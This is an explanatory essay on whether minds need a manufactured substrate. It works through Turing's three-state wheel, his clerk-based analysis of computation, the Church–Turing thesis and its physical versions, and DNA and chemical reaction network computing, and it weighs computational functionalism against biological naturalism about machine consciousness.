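# Must the Substrate of a Mind Be Built? Turing, DNA Computing and Machine Consciousness

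## What does it mean to say that a mind is software running on a substrate?

In computer science and the philosophy of mind, a substrate is the physical stuff that carries out a process, such as the transistors in a laptop, the neurons in a brain or strands of DNA in a test tube. The same calculation can run in many substrates. Clerks used to multiply on paper, and people have built computers out of water tanks, cogs and pulleys. Since the 1960s, many philosophers and scientists have applied this idea to minds. They think the mind is something like software, and the brain is the biological hardware that runs it. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes this view as the dominant one of recent decades.

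Laptops are manufactured, but brains and cells are not. This raises the question of whether software needs a manufactured machine and, if it doesn't, whether a mind does. In *Computing Consciousness*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2025, Cristopher Moore of the Santa Fe Institute held that any computation, "and perhaps any consciousness", can run on any substrate. The "perhaps" matters because what is true of computation may not be true of consciousness. A machine small enough to describe completely helps show why.

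### Turing's wheel

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s helped found the theory of computation, supplied one. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees once a second, so that it has three resting positions. An operator can stop it with a lever from outside, and a lamp lights in one of the three positions. Turing called the positions q1, q2 and q3, the settings of the lever i0 and i1, and the two conditions of the lamp o0 and o1. The whole machine then fits in a small table:

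| | Wheel now at q1 | Wheel now at q2 | Wheel now at q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, lever free (i0) | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next position, lever stopping the wheel (i1) | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lamp | off (o0) | off (o0) | on (o1) |

Suppose the wheel starts at q1 with the lever free. One click moves it to q2, and a second moves it to q3, where the lamp comes on. If the operator then pulls the lever, the wheel stays at q3 with the lamp lit until she releases the lever. The next click returns the wheel to q1. Anyone who knows the starting position and what the operator did with the lever can work out every later position. Turing measured the size of such machines by the base-two logarithm of their number of states. This gives about 1.6 for the wheel and about 165,000 for the computer then running at Manchester, but the same kind of table could in principle describe either.

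An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions for doing a job. Donald Knuth's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, adds that the procedure must end and that each step must be basic enough for a person to do with pencil and paper. The wheel's table is not an algorithm by that definition, because the wheel can go on clicking forever. But the operator can follow an algorithm for stopping it: look at the lamp; if it is off, allow one click and look again; if it is on, pull the lever and stop. This procedure ends within two clicks from any starting position.

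A program is a procedure written in a form that a particular machine or clerk can carry out. For Turing, programming a machine meant putting the right table of instructions into it. Nobody can do that with the wheel, because its table is fixed by how its parts fit together. A general-purpose computer keeps its table in a store, where a programmer can replace it. If the programmer loaded the wheel's table, the computer would mimic the wheel.

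Software means programs and algorithms considered apart from any one machine, and hardware means the equipment that runs them. The distinction can blur. James Moor, whose views are described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out in 1978 that what one professional calls software another may call hardware, and that some of the earliest programs were just patterns of levers.

Implementation is the relation between an abstract table and a physical process that carries it out. The simplest account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, says that a physical thing implements a table if its conditions can be paired with the table's states so that its physical changes match every transition in the table. For example, whenever the wheel is in a condition paired with q1 and the lever is free, it must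 go next into a condition paired with q2. The pairing allows some approximation. As Turing observed, everything really moves continuously, and a wheel passes through many angles on its way from q1 to q2. Treating it as having exactly three states is a convenient fiction, like treating a light switch as always either on or off. Philosophers disagree about how much implementation requires beyond a good match.

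### Gears, a notebook and a test tube

A clockmaker could build the wheel from brass as a ratchet with three teeth. The ratchet advances one tooth each time a clock spring releases it. The lever drops a catch between the teeth, and a bump on the rim closes the lamp's switch when the third tooth comes round.

A clerk could do the same job with a notebook. She writes "q1" at the top of a page. At each tick a colleague calls out "free" or "stop", and she looks up the entry in the table, crosses out the old position and writes the new one. When she writes "q3", she lights a candle. She doesn't need to know what the table is for. Turing had such people in mind when he explained digital computers, because in 1950 a "computer" could still be a person who calculated by fixed rules, with no authority to deviate from them.

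The molecular version takes a little more setting up. A chemical reaction network is a finite list of reactions between kinds of molecule. The letters in the list stand for unspecified kinds, or species, and for this reason Brijder (2018), in *Computing with Chemical Reaction Networks*, treats such lists as a high-level programming language, which chemists can afterwards translate into actual DNA. For the wheel, let the species Q1, Q2 and Q3 stand for the three positions, and let I0 and I1 stand for the two settings of the lever. Three reactions turn the wheel:

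- I0 + Q1 → Q2
- I0 + Q2 → Q3
- I0 + Q3 → Q1

Three more reactions leave the position unchanged: I1 + Q1 → Q1, and likewise for Q2 and Q3. Suppose a tube holds a single molecule of Q1 and, at each tick, we add one molecule of either I0 or I1. If the first is I0, only one reaction can happen, which uses up the I0 and turns Q1 into Q2. The tube then stays unchanged until the next tick. Adding an I1 uses up the I1 and leaves the position as it was. If the species chosen for Q3 glows, it serves as the lamp.

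Real chemistry is messier than this example, and nobody would want to run a machine on one molecule. In *Robust Biomolecular Finite Automata*, Klinge, Lathrop and Lutz (2015) gave a general method for turning any finite automaton (a machine that, like the wheel, has a finite table of states and inputs) into a reaction network that uses concentrations instead. They proved that the network still gives the right answer when the concentrations and reaction rates are slightly off. By their formulas, a machine with the wheel's three states, two inputs and six transitions needs 16 species and 21 reactions, plus a second set of reactions to clean up the input signal. Part of the increase over the six reactions above is needed to make the network reliable. The result is mathematical, though they judged that laboratories could already build small machines of this kind.

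Turing's brass wheel, the clerk's ink and the tube's glowing molecules have very little in common physically, but their states follow one another in the same pattern. The wheel moves once a second, while the clerk might need ten seconds for a step and the tube might need an hour. All three still follow the table, because it doesn't specify how long a step takes.

### Two senses of "built"

People who say that software needs something physically built may mean only that it needs something that exists in physical form, or they may mean that it needs something people manufactured to a design. A brain, like a liver, exists in physical form, but nobody manufactured it.

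Software needs something physical to run on, because a running program is a series of changes and something has to undergo them. Moor made the stronger claim that no program exists without a physical realisation, even if only on a sheet of paper. The philosopher Nurbay Irmak has argued against this, saying that software can outlast all its copies as long as somebody remembers the algorithm. Their dispute is about storage, so it makes little difference to what a running program needs.

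Whether the physical thing that runs the software must also be manufactured is harder to say, and some definitions settle the question in advance. William Duncan, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines hardware as an artifact whose function is to carry out a specified computation. He takes an artifact to be something that somebody constructed for a purpose, so unmanufactured hardware would be a contradiction in terms. William Rapaport, by contrast, defines a computational system as any plausible physical implementation of something equivalent to a universal Turing machine (an idealised device that can carry out any other machine's table when given that table as data), and natural systems may qualify. Choosing between these definitions by stipulation would settle only how we use the word "hardware", and we would learn nothing about cells or brains. "Substrate" is the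 more useful term because it implies something physical but leaves open whether anyone made it.

None of the three versions of the wheel is a clean test, because people had a hand in each. The clockmaker manufactured the gears, chemists would have to design the molecules, and although nobody manufactured the clerk, somebody wrote out her table and taught her to read it. A cleaner case would be something nobody arranged, such as a hypothetical protein in a pond bacterium that has three stable shapes and glows in the third. Each pulse of a nutrient pushes the protein into its next shape, unless a salt ion sits in a certain pocket and locks it. A biologist could write down Turing's table for that protein, but it would not automatically follow that the protein computes. Scientists also model rivers and planetary systems with computer programs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points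 out, and few of them think that a river is a computer.

### Cups, hard drives and pains

Philosophers call a kind of state multiply realisable if several different kinds of physical basis can give rise to it, as the brass wheel and the notebook illustrate. Pain is the standard example in the philosophy of mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. Putnam noted in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, and that their nervous systems differ so much that it is hard to believe they all share a single physical-chemical state. Another example is memory, which Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, locates in the hippocampus in humans and in structures called mushroom bodies in bees.

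The biological evidence is more mixed than these examples suggest. In one experiment, researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see to some extent. This seems to be a case of one ability with two physical bases. Sceptics, whose case Polger outlines, reply that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their hearing cortex had taken on some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. So it is unclear both whether the ability was the same and whether its physical basis was different.

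Computation is a stronger case than memory, which might run on several kinds of cell and still need cells. In the standard view, computation is substrate-neutral, meaning that it depends only on how the parts are organised, whatever they are made of. The BSPS's review of *Physical Computation*, by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, contrasts this with digestion, which depends on the biochemistry of particular enzymes and organs, so levers and pulleys in the same arrangement could not digest anything.

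These differences are matters of degree, and Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, put them on a scale. The scale runs from complete substrate dependence, where only one physical basis will do, to complete substrate independence, where anything will do. Everything in between is substrate flexible to some degree. A hydrogen atom of the ordinary isotope is close to the dependent end. Cups are much more flexible, since they can be glass or ceramic, and so are hard drives, which can be magnetic, optical or solid-state. Neither is completely substrate independent, because a cup can't be made of air or a hard drive of cheese.

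The wheel's table is highly flexible about its substrate, but not completely independent of it. Whatever carries it out needs three states that stay distinct and some way for an input to move it from one to the next, so a puff of smoke could not do it. People who speak of "substrate independence" therefore usually mean something weaker than the term suggests. *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* (Chirimuuta, 2026) explains it as meaning only that a thing does not rely on any one kind of physical basis, which is flexibility on Pober and Schwitzgebel's scale.

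Where something falls on the scale also depends on how finely we describe it. Pober and Schwitzgebel give the example that many materials can make a corkscrew, but far fewer can make a corkscrew of moulded plastic in one exact shape. The same is true of the wheel. If we only require something that follows Turing's table, the clerk will do, but she may be too slow if it must run at one step per second. If we also require the sound of brass on brass, only something very like the original will do. Much of the argument about minds is over which description is the right starting point.

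### From computing to being conscious

Nothing in the example so far has involved consciousness, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth separates from intelligence at the start of *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Intelligence concerns what a system can do. One definition he cites is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and an ant that finds its way home across a desert shows some of it. For consciousness, he follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. A bat probably meets this definition, and a stone probably doesn't. A machine might in principle reason very well without feeling anything, and a creature that reasons badly might still feel a great deal.

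Computational functionalism, one of the two main views on whether machines could be conscious, holds in Seth's wording that computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness. It grew out of functionalism, which identifies a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state injury causes and that in turn causes wincing and the wish for relief. On Chirimuuta's stronger version, consciousness is essentially a kind of computation, so a being that computes nothing could not be conscious.

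Biological naturalism, as Seth uses the term, is the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) lists Seth, Peter Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block and John Searle among its supporters, and adds that it is not always clear which property of animal bodies computers are supposed to lack.

Three claims tend to get mixed together in talk of minds as software:

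- Computation is substrate-neutral: different materials can carry out the same computation.
- Computing systems need not be manufactured: something that grew or evolved can compute.
- Computation fixes consciousness: any system that carries out the right computation is conscious, whatever its material.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the rest. Someone who reserves the word "computer" for artifacts can agree that brass and DNA both implement Turing's table and still deny that the pond protein does. A biological naturalist can grant that cells and brains compute, but hold that some of them are conscious because they are alive, not because they compute. Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that consciousness could occur in very different materials, given the likely chemical variety of intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. They deliberately avoid committing to computational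 functionalism, so their argument does not tie consciousness to computation.

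## Did Turing's idea of computation require a manufactured machine?

When Turing published his paper on computable numbers in 1936, nobody had built an electronic computer, and the only computers were clerks who calculated by hand. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) reports that business, government and research employed many thousands of them. Turing modelled his machine on these clerks, so his idea of computation didn't require a manufactured machine. He had more trouble with the word "machine" later, when he asked whether machines could think.

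### The clerk and her paper

The German mathematician David Hilbert famously asked whether there is a general method for deciding if any given formula of a standard system of logic has a proof in that system. To show that no such method exists, Turing needed an exact account of what counts as a method, and he got one by examining what a person does when calculating.

Turing's clerk writes in a single row of squares, like one line of a child's arithmetic book, because calculation never requires a page's second dimension. She uses only finitely many symbols, since in an infinite stock some would be too alike to tell apart. She can take in only a limited number of squares at once, just as nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. She also has only finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation, for much the same reason as with the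 symbols. In a single step, she changes at most one symbol or moves her attention a limited distance along the row, and she may also change her state of mind. Her next step depends only on her state of mind and the symbols in front of her.

A state of mind may seem an odd thing to include in a machine's specification. Turing replaced it with a written note by supposing that the clerk does only one step at a sitting. After each step she writes down how to continue, leaves the room and forgets the work. The note and the symbols in the row determine what she does next, including what she writes in the next note, so someone else could return in her place and continue in the same way.

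A Turing machine is the same arrangement without the person. It has a tape with as many squares as the job needs and a scanner that reads one square at a time. For each state and scanned symbol, a finite table specifies what to print, which way to move and which state comes next. The three-state wheel had a table but no tape, so its only memory was its position.

Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, leaving an empty square after each digit. With Copeland's letters for the states, the table is:

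| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | move right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, move right | d |
| d | blank | move right | a |

A person can run it by hand with a row of empty squares, a finger on the leftmost square and the letter "a" written on a scrap of paper. The top line applies, so the person writes 0 in the square, moves the finger one square right and changes the "a" to "b". The square under the finger is empty, so they move right again and change the "b" to "c". They then write 1, move right and change the "c" to "d". Finally, they move right once more and change the "d" back to "a". After these four steps, the row holds 0, a gap, 1 and another gap, and the cycle repeats from the fifth square.

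Turing also gave a version with a single state. If the scanned square is empty, print 0; if it holds a 0, move two squares right and print 1; if it holds a 1, move two squares right and print 0. The last digit on the tape now determines the next one, as the states did in the longer table. The sequence is the same whether the memory is in the worker or on the paper.

### A table that is also data

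Turing next showed how to write any table as a number. He replaced each state with a D followed by As, with one A for state a, two for b and so on. He replaced each symbol with a D followed by Cs, so a blank is D, 0 is DC and 1 is DCC. The top line of the table above (in state a, on a blank, print 0, move right, go to b) becomes DADDCRDAA. Swapping letters for digits, with A as 1, C as 2, D as 3, R as 5 and a closing semicolon as 7, gives 3133253117. The whole table becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317, and anyone who knows the code can turn that number back into the table.

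Since the table is now a string of symbols, it can be written on a tape. Turing asked his readers to imagine a machine that has another machine's rules written inside it and refers to them at each step. If someone can replace those rules with others, the machine is very close to what he called the universal machine.

The universal machine has one fixed table. An operator writes the coded table of another machine at the start of the tape and starts the universal machine. Further along the tape, the universal machine keeps a running record of the other machine's state, its scanner's position and the symbols it has printed. At each step, it finds the line of the coded table that matches the latest entry in the record, carries out that line and writes a new entry. Given the code for the four-line table, it would print 0, 1, 0, 1 among its working notes. Turing's description of the universal machine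 looks short because he abbreviated heavily; by a count that Copeland cites, the full version would take nearly 4,000 lines. Turing later wrote that such a machine replaces the engineering problem of making different machines for different jobs with the office work of programming one machine.

Turing used the same coding to answer Hilbert's question. Suppose a machine D could read any coded table and report whether the machine it describes goes on printing digits for ever or gets stuck. Turing combined D with the universal machine to make a new machine, H. It tests the whole numbers one at a time, picks out those that code for machines that never get stuck, and prints one digit from each: the first digit of the first machine's sequence, the second digit of the second machine's, and so on. Every stage of H's work comes to an end, so H never gets stuck. But H eventually reaches its own number.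 It must then work out a digit of its own sequence for which the only instruction is to work out that digit, so it gets stuck. This contradiction means that D can't exist. Turing then showed that a machine for deciding whether formulas have proofs would also solve a problem of this kind, so it can't exist either. To conclude that no method exists, he had to assume that his machines can carry out every method a clerk could follow.

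### Paper machines

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing wrote that a man with paper, a pencil and a rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". He called a person working from written rules a "paper machine". A clerk can look up lines in a coded table as well as a machine's scanner can, so with enough time and paper she can do whatever the universal machine does.

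Turing experimented with paper machines because he had no electronic one to use. For one of them, he devised rules for playing "a not very bad game of chess". A weak player in one room exchanged moves with either a second weak player or an operator following the rules by hand in another room. Turing thought the first player might find it quite hard to tell which, and mentioned that he had done something like this himself. He also simulated on paper a machine that learnt from "pleasure" and "pain" signals, followed it for thousands of steps and trained it into a universal machine. He admitted that he had given it a separate memory to make this feasible, and that the training was too unlike the teaching of a child.

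The clerk is still a poor example of a computer that nobody made, since somebody writes her rules and trains her to follow them. Turing came closer to such an example when he considered the brain. He suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", a network with largely random connections, which upbringing could organise into a universal machine "or something like it". An adult with such a cortex would obey any order, however ridiculous, and become comatose when the orders ran out. Turing granted that most people behave quite differently, but he thought the resemblance was still very great. He also thought that such a network could grow without a very complex system of genes.

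Turing's model network consisted of units with two inputs each, which give 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. He claimed that a trainable version could do any job if it had enough units. Copeland and Diane Proudfoot later found a mistake in this claim. Turing's adjustable connections either blocked a signal or reversed it, and a network of that kind can't, for example, report whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Adding the option of passing a signal on unchanged fixes the problem. The model shows that Turing saw nothing contradictory in a universal machine that grew, though it isn't much evidence about real brains.

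### "Men born in the usual manner"

In 1950 Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. He then had to decide what counted as a machine in the game.

Turing wanted to allow every kind of engineering technique, and to allow machines whose builders had worked by trial and error and couldn't explain how the machines worked. He also wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner". It is hard to write a definition that meets all these conditions. Requiring the engineers to be all of one sex would rule out ordinary birth, but they could probably still rear a complete person from a single skin cell. Turing wrote that this would deserve "the very highest praise" as biology, but that we wouldn't be inclined to call it constructing a thinking machine.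 He therefore gave up on allowing every technique and admitted only digital computers, the machines that had prompted interest in the subject.

Turing barred ordinary people from entering the imitation game as machines, but this doesn't show that he thought only manufactured things could compute. He had to bar them whatever he thought of their brains, because the game would otherwise be trivial. The person grown from a skin cell is a harder case, because engineers would have produced him on purpose but the cell would have done most of the building. Turing could say that this wasn't construction, but he had no general rule for telling construction from growth, so he identified his machines by what they can do instead. He explained what they can do by returning to the clerk, saying that a digital computer is meant to carry out any operation that a human computer could.

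### Wheels, cards and electricity

Turing divided a digital computer into a store, an executive unit that does the individual operations, and a control that makes sure they are done in the right order. The store corresponds to the clerk's paper, including the paper that holds her rules. Instructions are also numbers in the store. In his example, 6809430217 is the instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result in 4302. The final 17 stands for this kind of addition.

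This description does not mention electricity. In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Charles Babbage planned a digital computer, the Analytical Engine, that would have worked entirely by wheels and cards. Turing estimated that it would have been faster than a human clerk but about a hundred times slower than the Manchester machine. He used it to argue against what he called a superstition, the importance people attached to modern computers and nervous systems both being electrical. Babbage's engine was not electrical, and all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, so Turing concluded that electricity "cannot be of theoretical importance". Computers and nervous systems both use it because it is good for fast signalling. Chemistry matters at least as much as electricity in nerves, and some computers of the time stored their data as sound. Babbage never finished the engine, but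 his design was enough to support Turing's point about what could work in principle.

Most of this depends on Turing's claim that all digital computers are "in a sense equivalent". He argued that discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another as the wheel does, can be predicted from their tables. Predicting one is a calculation, so a digital computer with enough storage can do it. If the computer is also fast enough, an interrogator couldn't tell it from the original by its answers. Digital computers are themselves discrete-state machines, so each can mimic every other.

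The argument depends on the states being discrete. Turing pointed out that in the world at large, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills someone a year later. Small errors don't grow like this in a discrete-state machine, so a reasonably accurate description of its present state is enough to predict it many steps ahead.

Real machines still differ in speed and storage. The clerk is very slow but has a surprising amount of storage. Turing calculated that 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 digits, have about as many possible states as three Manchester machines combined.

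So discrete-state machines are interchangeable as far as their answers go. The argument doesn't depend on who made them, and it would apply to a grown thing with a suitable table as much as to Babbage's engine. Whether any grown thing has such a table is a separate question. The argument also covers only jobs that consist of taking in and giving out symbols. In a 1951 BBC talk, which Copeland reprints, Turing said that a digital computer could replace any rival calculating machine, but not a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope.

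In the same talk he extended the argument to brains, saying that if a brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He acknowledged that this assumes the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, and nobody knew how to do that calculation. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy made such prediction impossible even in theory. The computer also needs enough storage, which Turing put at a hundred Manchester machines or more. Going by his 1950 figure, that is only about two megabytes, so storage on that scale stopped being an obstacle long ago, but the assumption about predictability is much harder to check.

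### Nerves, sonnets and porridge

The brain may also not be discrete. In 1948 Turing classed it as probably continuous. He added that discreteness is convenient for theorists but serves no evolutionary purpose, so we couldn't expect nature to produce truly discrete brains. In 1950 he was more definite, writing that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error in information about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing one.

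Turing replied that the interrogator couldn't take advantage of this. He compared the brain with a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine whose answers are slightly inexact. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what an analyser would print when asked for the value of π. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and the interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

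This is a good reply about the game, where the machine only has to give answers of the right sort. The reply doesn't show that the computer goes through the same process as the analyser, or even that it gives the same answer on a given occasion. Someone who thinks continuous changes in the brain matter for something other than typed answers can accept the whole reply and still hold that view.

That something might be consciousness. In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, you could only be sure that a machine or another person thinks by being that machine or person. We usually accept "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead. He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to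 abandon their argument if a machine could defend its choice of words in a sonnet as well as a good student in an oral exam.

That is an argument about evidence, and it leaves open what makes a system conscious. Turing thought there was some mystery about consciousness, including something of a paradox in any attempt to say where it is, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering his question about the game. He treated the brain's material similarly in a 1952 BBC discussion, saying that we aren't interested in the fact that it "has the consistency of cold porridge". Few people would disagree that the brain's consistency is irrelevant, but this doesn't tell us whether the chemistry of living cells is irrelevant too.

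### From clerks to physics

In 1936, Turing had to assume that his machines can carry out any method a clerk could follow. This assumption is now called the Church–Turing thesis, because the American logician Alonzo Church had independently reached an equivalent claim by a different route. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is roughly what Knuth called an algorithm, with the added condition that following it takes no insight or ingenuity.

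Turing, Church and others defined computation in very different ways, but their definitions turned out to cover the same functions, which many people take as strong evidence for the Church–Turing thesis. Turing didn't think the thesis could be proved mathematically, and he wrote of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". The logician Kurt Gödel admired Turing's definition but questioned the assumption that a mind has finitely many states, arguing that a mind is constantly developing.

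Readers often take the thesis to set a limit on all machines, and even people close to Turing disagreed about what he had analysed. His teacher Max Newman said he was analysing the general notion of a computing machine. According to the Routledge Encyclopaedia of The Philosophy of Science's *Turing* (2002), Turing's student Robin Gandy objected that this gave a false impression. Szabo, in *Human and Machine Computation*, sides with Gandy and calls the machine reading "a clear misinterpretation". Newman may have been right about what excited Turing, but the premises of Turing's main argument all concern what a person can see, remember or write.

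Claims about machines in general, or about nature, therefore need arguments of their own. Philosophers distinguish a modest physical version of the thesis from a bold one:

| Thesis | Subject | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing | A person following a method with paper and pencil | A Turing machine can compute whatever she can |
| Modest physical version | Any physical system that computes | A Turing machine can compute whatever it can |
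| Bold physical version | Any physical system at all | A Turing machine can simulate its behaviour |

*Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* defines the physical thesis in the modest way and warns that people often confuse it with the original.

Gandy defended a modest version in 1980. He described a machine by its possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next, and he limited how many levels of parts within parts it can have. He also required that it can be assembled from parts of limited size in only one way. Finally, each part's next state may depend only on its neighbourhood, a condition he called local causality. Unlike the clerk, such a machine can change in many places at once, as can the grids of cells that John von Neumann used for his self-reproducing automata. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can still compute anything that such a machine can.

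Turing appealed to what a person can take in, but Gandy appealed to physics. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) explains that Gandy based local causality on the theory of relativity, and that his proof fails without this condition. According to *Practical intractability* (2012), significantly weakening the other conditions in almost any way makes every function on the whole numbers calculable. Gandy noted that the limit wouldn't hold in a Newtonian world with rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed.

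The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that exceeds the limit on what Turing machines can compute. Its first step takes one moment, its second half a moment, its third a quarter and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps within two moments. It writes 0 on a chosen square and then imitates another Turing machine, going back to change the 0 to 1 only if that machine halts. After two moments, the square shows whether the other machine ever halts, which no ordinary Turing machine can determine in every case. A physical version would have to move its tape faster and faster without limit, which relativity forbids.

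Gandy's proof covers only machines that work in discrete, deterministic steps, and he explicitly excluded analogue machines. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) proves a quantum version, again from assumptions about physics, such as limits on the density and speed of information.

In 1985 David Deutsch proposed the principle that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable" physical system, which would include cells and brains as well as anything people build. He argued that an ordinary Turing machine can't do this, because classical physics allows a continuum of states and a Turing machine has only discrete ones. So he described a universal quantum computer and asserted, without proof, that it could. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* rejects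 Deutsch's further suggestion that his principle underlies the Church–Turing thesis. That seems right, because Turing's argument about clerks would hold even if some natural process turned out to be beyond any computer.

People arguing about minds have confused these claims. John Searle wrote in 1992 that a digital computer can obviously simulate the brain, because by Church's thesis it can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Church's and Turing's arguments don't support this at all, since they concern what a person can calculate by rote. Searle may still be right that a computer could simulate a brain, but that depends on the laws of physics and on how brains work.

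## How can molecules carry out a program?

Cells contain long chain molecules that resemble a Turing machine's tape. Some enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) move along these molecules one unit at a time, like the machine's scanner. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, used this resemblance to describe a Turing machine whose tape is a single long molecule in a liquid. Later researchers showed that molecules can also compute without a tape. The computation can rely on the number of each kind of molecule in a stirred liquid, or on the way molecules fit together in a growing crystal.

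### Bennett's enzymes

DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, each carrying one of four bases: A, T, C or G. When a cell uses a gene, an enzyme called RNA polymerase copies that stretch of DNA into RNA, a similar chain. *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett, 1982) describes this enzyme as a tape-copying machine. In each cycle, it takes a nucleotide from the surrounding liquid, one that matches the next base on the DNA, and joins it to the end of the new RNA. It also releases a small leftover molecule, pyrophosphate, and moves one base along the DNA.

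Random thermal motion brings the molecules together and bends them into position. Sometimes it also runs the cycle backwards, so that the enzyme removes the last nucleotide and moves back one step. Cells keep the process going forwards by supplying fresh nucleotides and clearing away the pyrophosphate. In bacteria, the enzyme copies about 30 nucleotides a second with fewer than one mistake in 10,000. If a chemist kept the nucleotides only 10 per cent above the level at which forward and backward steps balance, the enzyme would take 11 steps forward for every 10 back. The backward steps aren't mistakes, because later steps replace the nucleotides they remove. But every step carries some risk of a mistake, and so much going back and forth would raise the error rate to about one in 1,000.

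RNA polymerase can only copy, but Bennett also described a hypothetical Turing machine. Its tape is a long molecule, with one chemical group standing for 0 and another for 1. An extra group, attached at one place, marks the scanner's position and the machine's state. The surrounding liquid contains one kind of enzyme for each rule in the table. For example, the enzyme for the rule "in state α on a 0, print 1, move right and enter state β" carries a 1 group and a β group, and fits only where an α group sits at a 0. It replaces the 0 with the 1, removes the α, attaches the β at the next square to the right and drops off, ready for reuse. A fuel molecule such as ATP, which cells use to power many reactions, drives the process forwards.

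Turing's four-line table for printing 0 and 1 alternately would need four kinds of enzyme. A universal machine would need many more, though Bennett noted that it can work with a few dozen states. He also pointed out that some real enzymes have several very specific binding sites, but his machine would need custom-made enzymes, and he did not say how to make them.

The machine would also step backwards at random. This does no harm if each arrangement of the tape could have come from only one earlier arrangement, because the machine then retraces its own path. Turing's four-line table meets this condition. A rule that erases symbols doesn't, because a blank square might have held either a 0 or a 1, so the machine could step back to an arrangement it was never in. Bennett proposed driving such steps harder, which uses a little more energy, or having the machine keep a record of whatever it would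 otherwise erase. He also sketched a clockwork version with parts so loose that thermal motion alone moves them, so the scheme doesn't depend on enzymes.

### Computing with counts

Molecules in a well-stirred liquid have no fixed order, so they can't store symbols as a tape does. But they can store numbers, as the count of each kind of molecule. The reactions in a chemical reaction network, such as the one that imitated Turing's wheel, change these counts. A reaction can happen whenever enough of its starting molecules are present. If several reactions are possible, the next one is random, and the odds depend on how fast each reaction is and how many molecules can take part in it.

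For example, these four reactions find the larger of two numbers:

- X1 → Y + Z1
- X2 → Y + Z2
- Z1 + Z2 → K
- K + Y → nothing

"Nothing" here means waste that takes no further part. The numbers of X1 and X2 at the start are the input, and the number of Y at the end is the output. If the tube starts with 3 molecules of X1 and 5 of X2, and each reaction runs as often as it can before the next begins, the counts change like this:

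| | X1 | X2 | Z1 | Z2 | K | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first two reactions | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| After the third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| After the fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The first two reactions add the inputs, producing 8 Y. The third pairs off Z1 with Z2 until one runs out, so it makes as many K as the smaller input, which is 3. Each K then removes one Y, leaving 5.

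In a real tube, the reactions would overlap. A K might form and remove a Y before most of the X2 had reacted. The tube would still end with 5 Y, because the number of times each reaction happens doesn't depend on the order or speed of the reactions. This is useful because chemists can't set reaction speeds exactly.

Chen, Doty and Soloveichik (2012) showed in *Deterministic Function Computation with Chemical Reaction Networks* that the functions networks can compute with this guarantee are exactly the semilinear ones, roughly those made of finitely many straight pieces. The larger of two numbers has two pieces, one where the output equals the first input and one where it equals the second. Doubling is also semilinear, and so is halving and rounding down, which takes the single reaction 2X → Y.

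Multiplication isn't semilinear. If one input is 2, each extra molecule of the other must add 2 to the output; if it is 3, each must add 3, and so on. This requires infinitely many pieces, and no finite list of reactions can produce them all without risk of error. Computing squares and powers of two without that risk is impossible for a similar reason.

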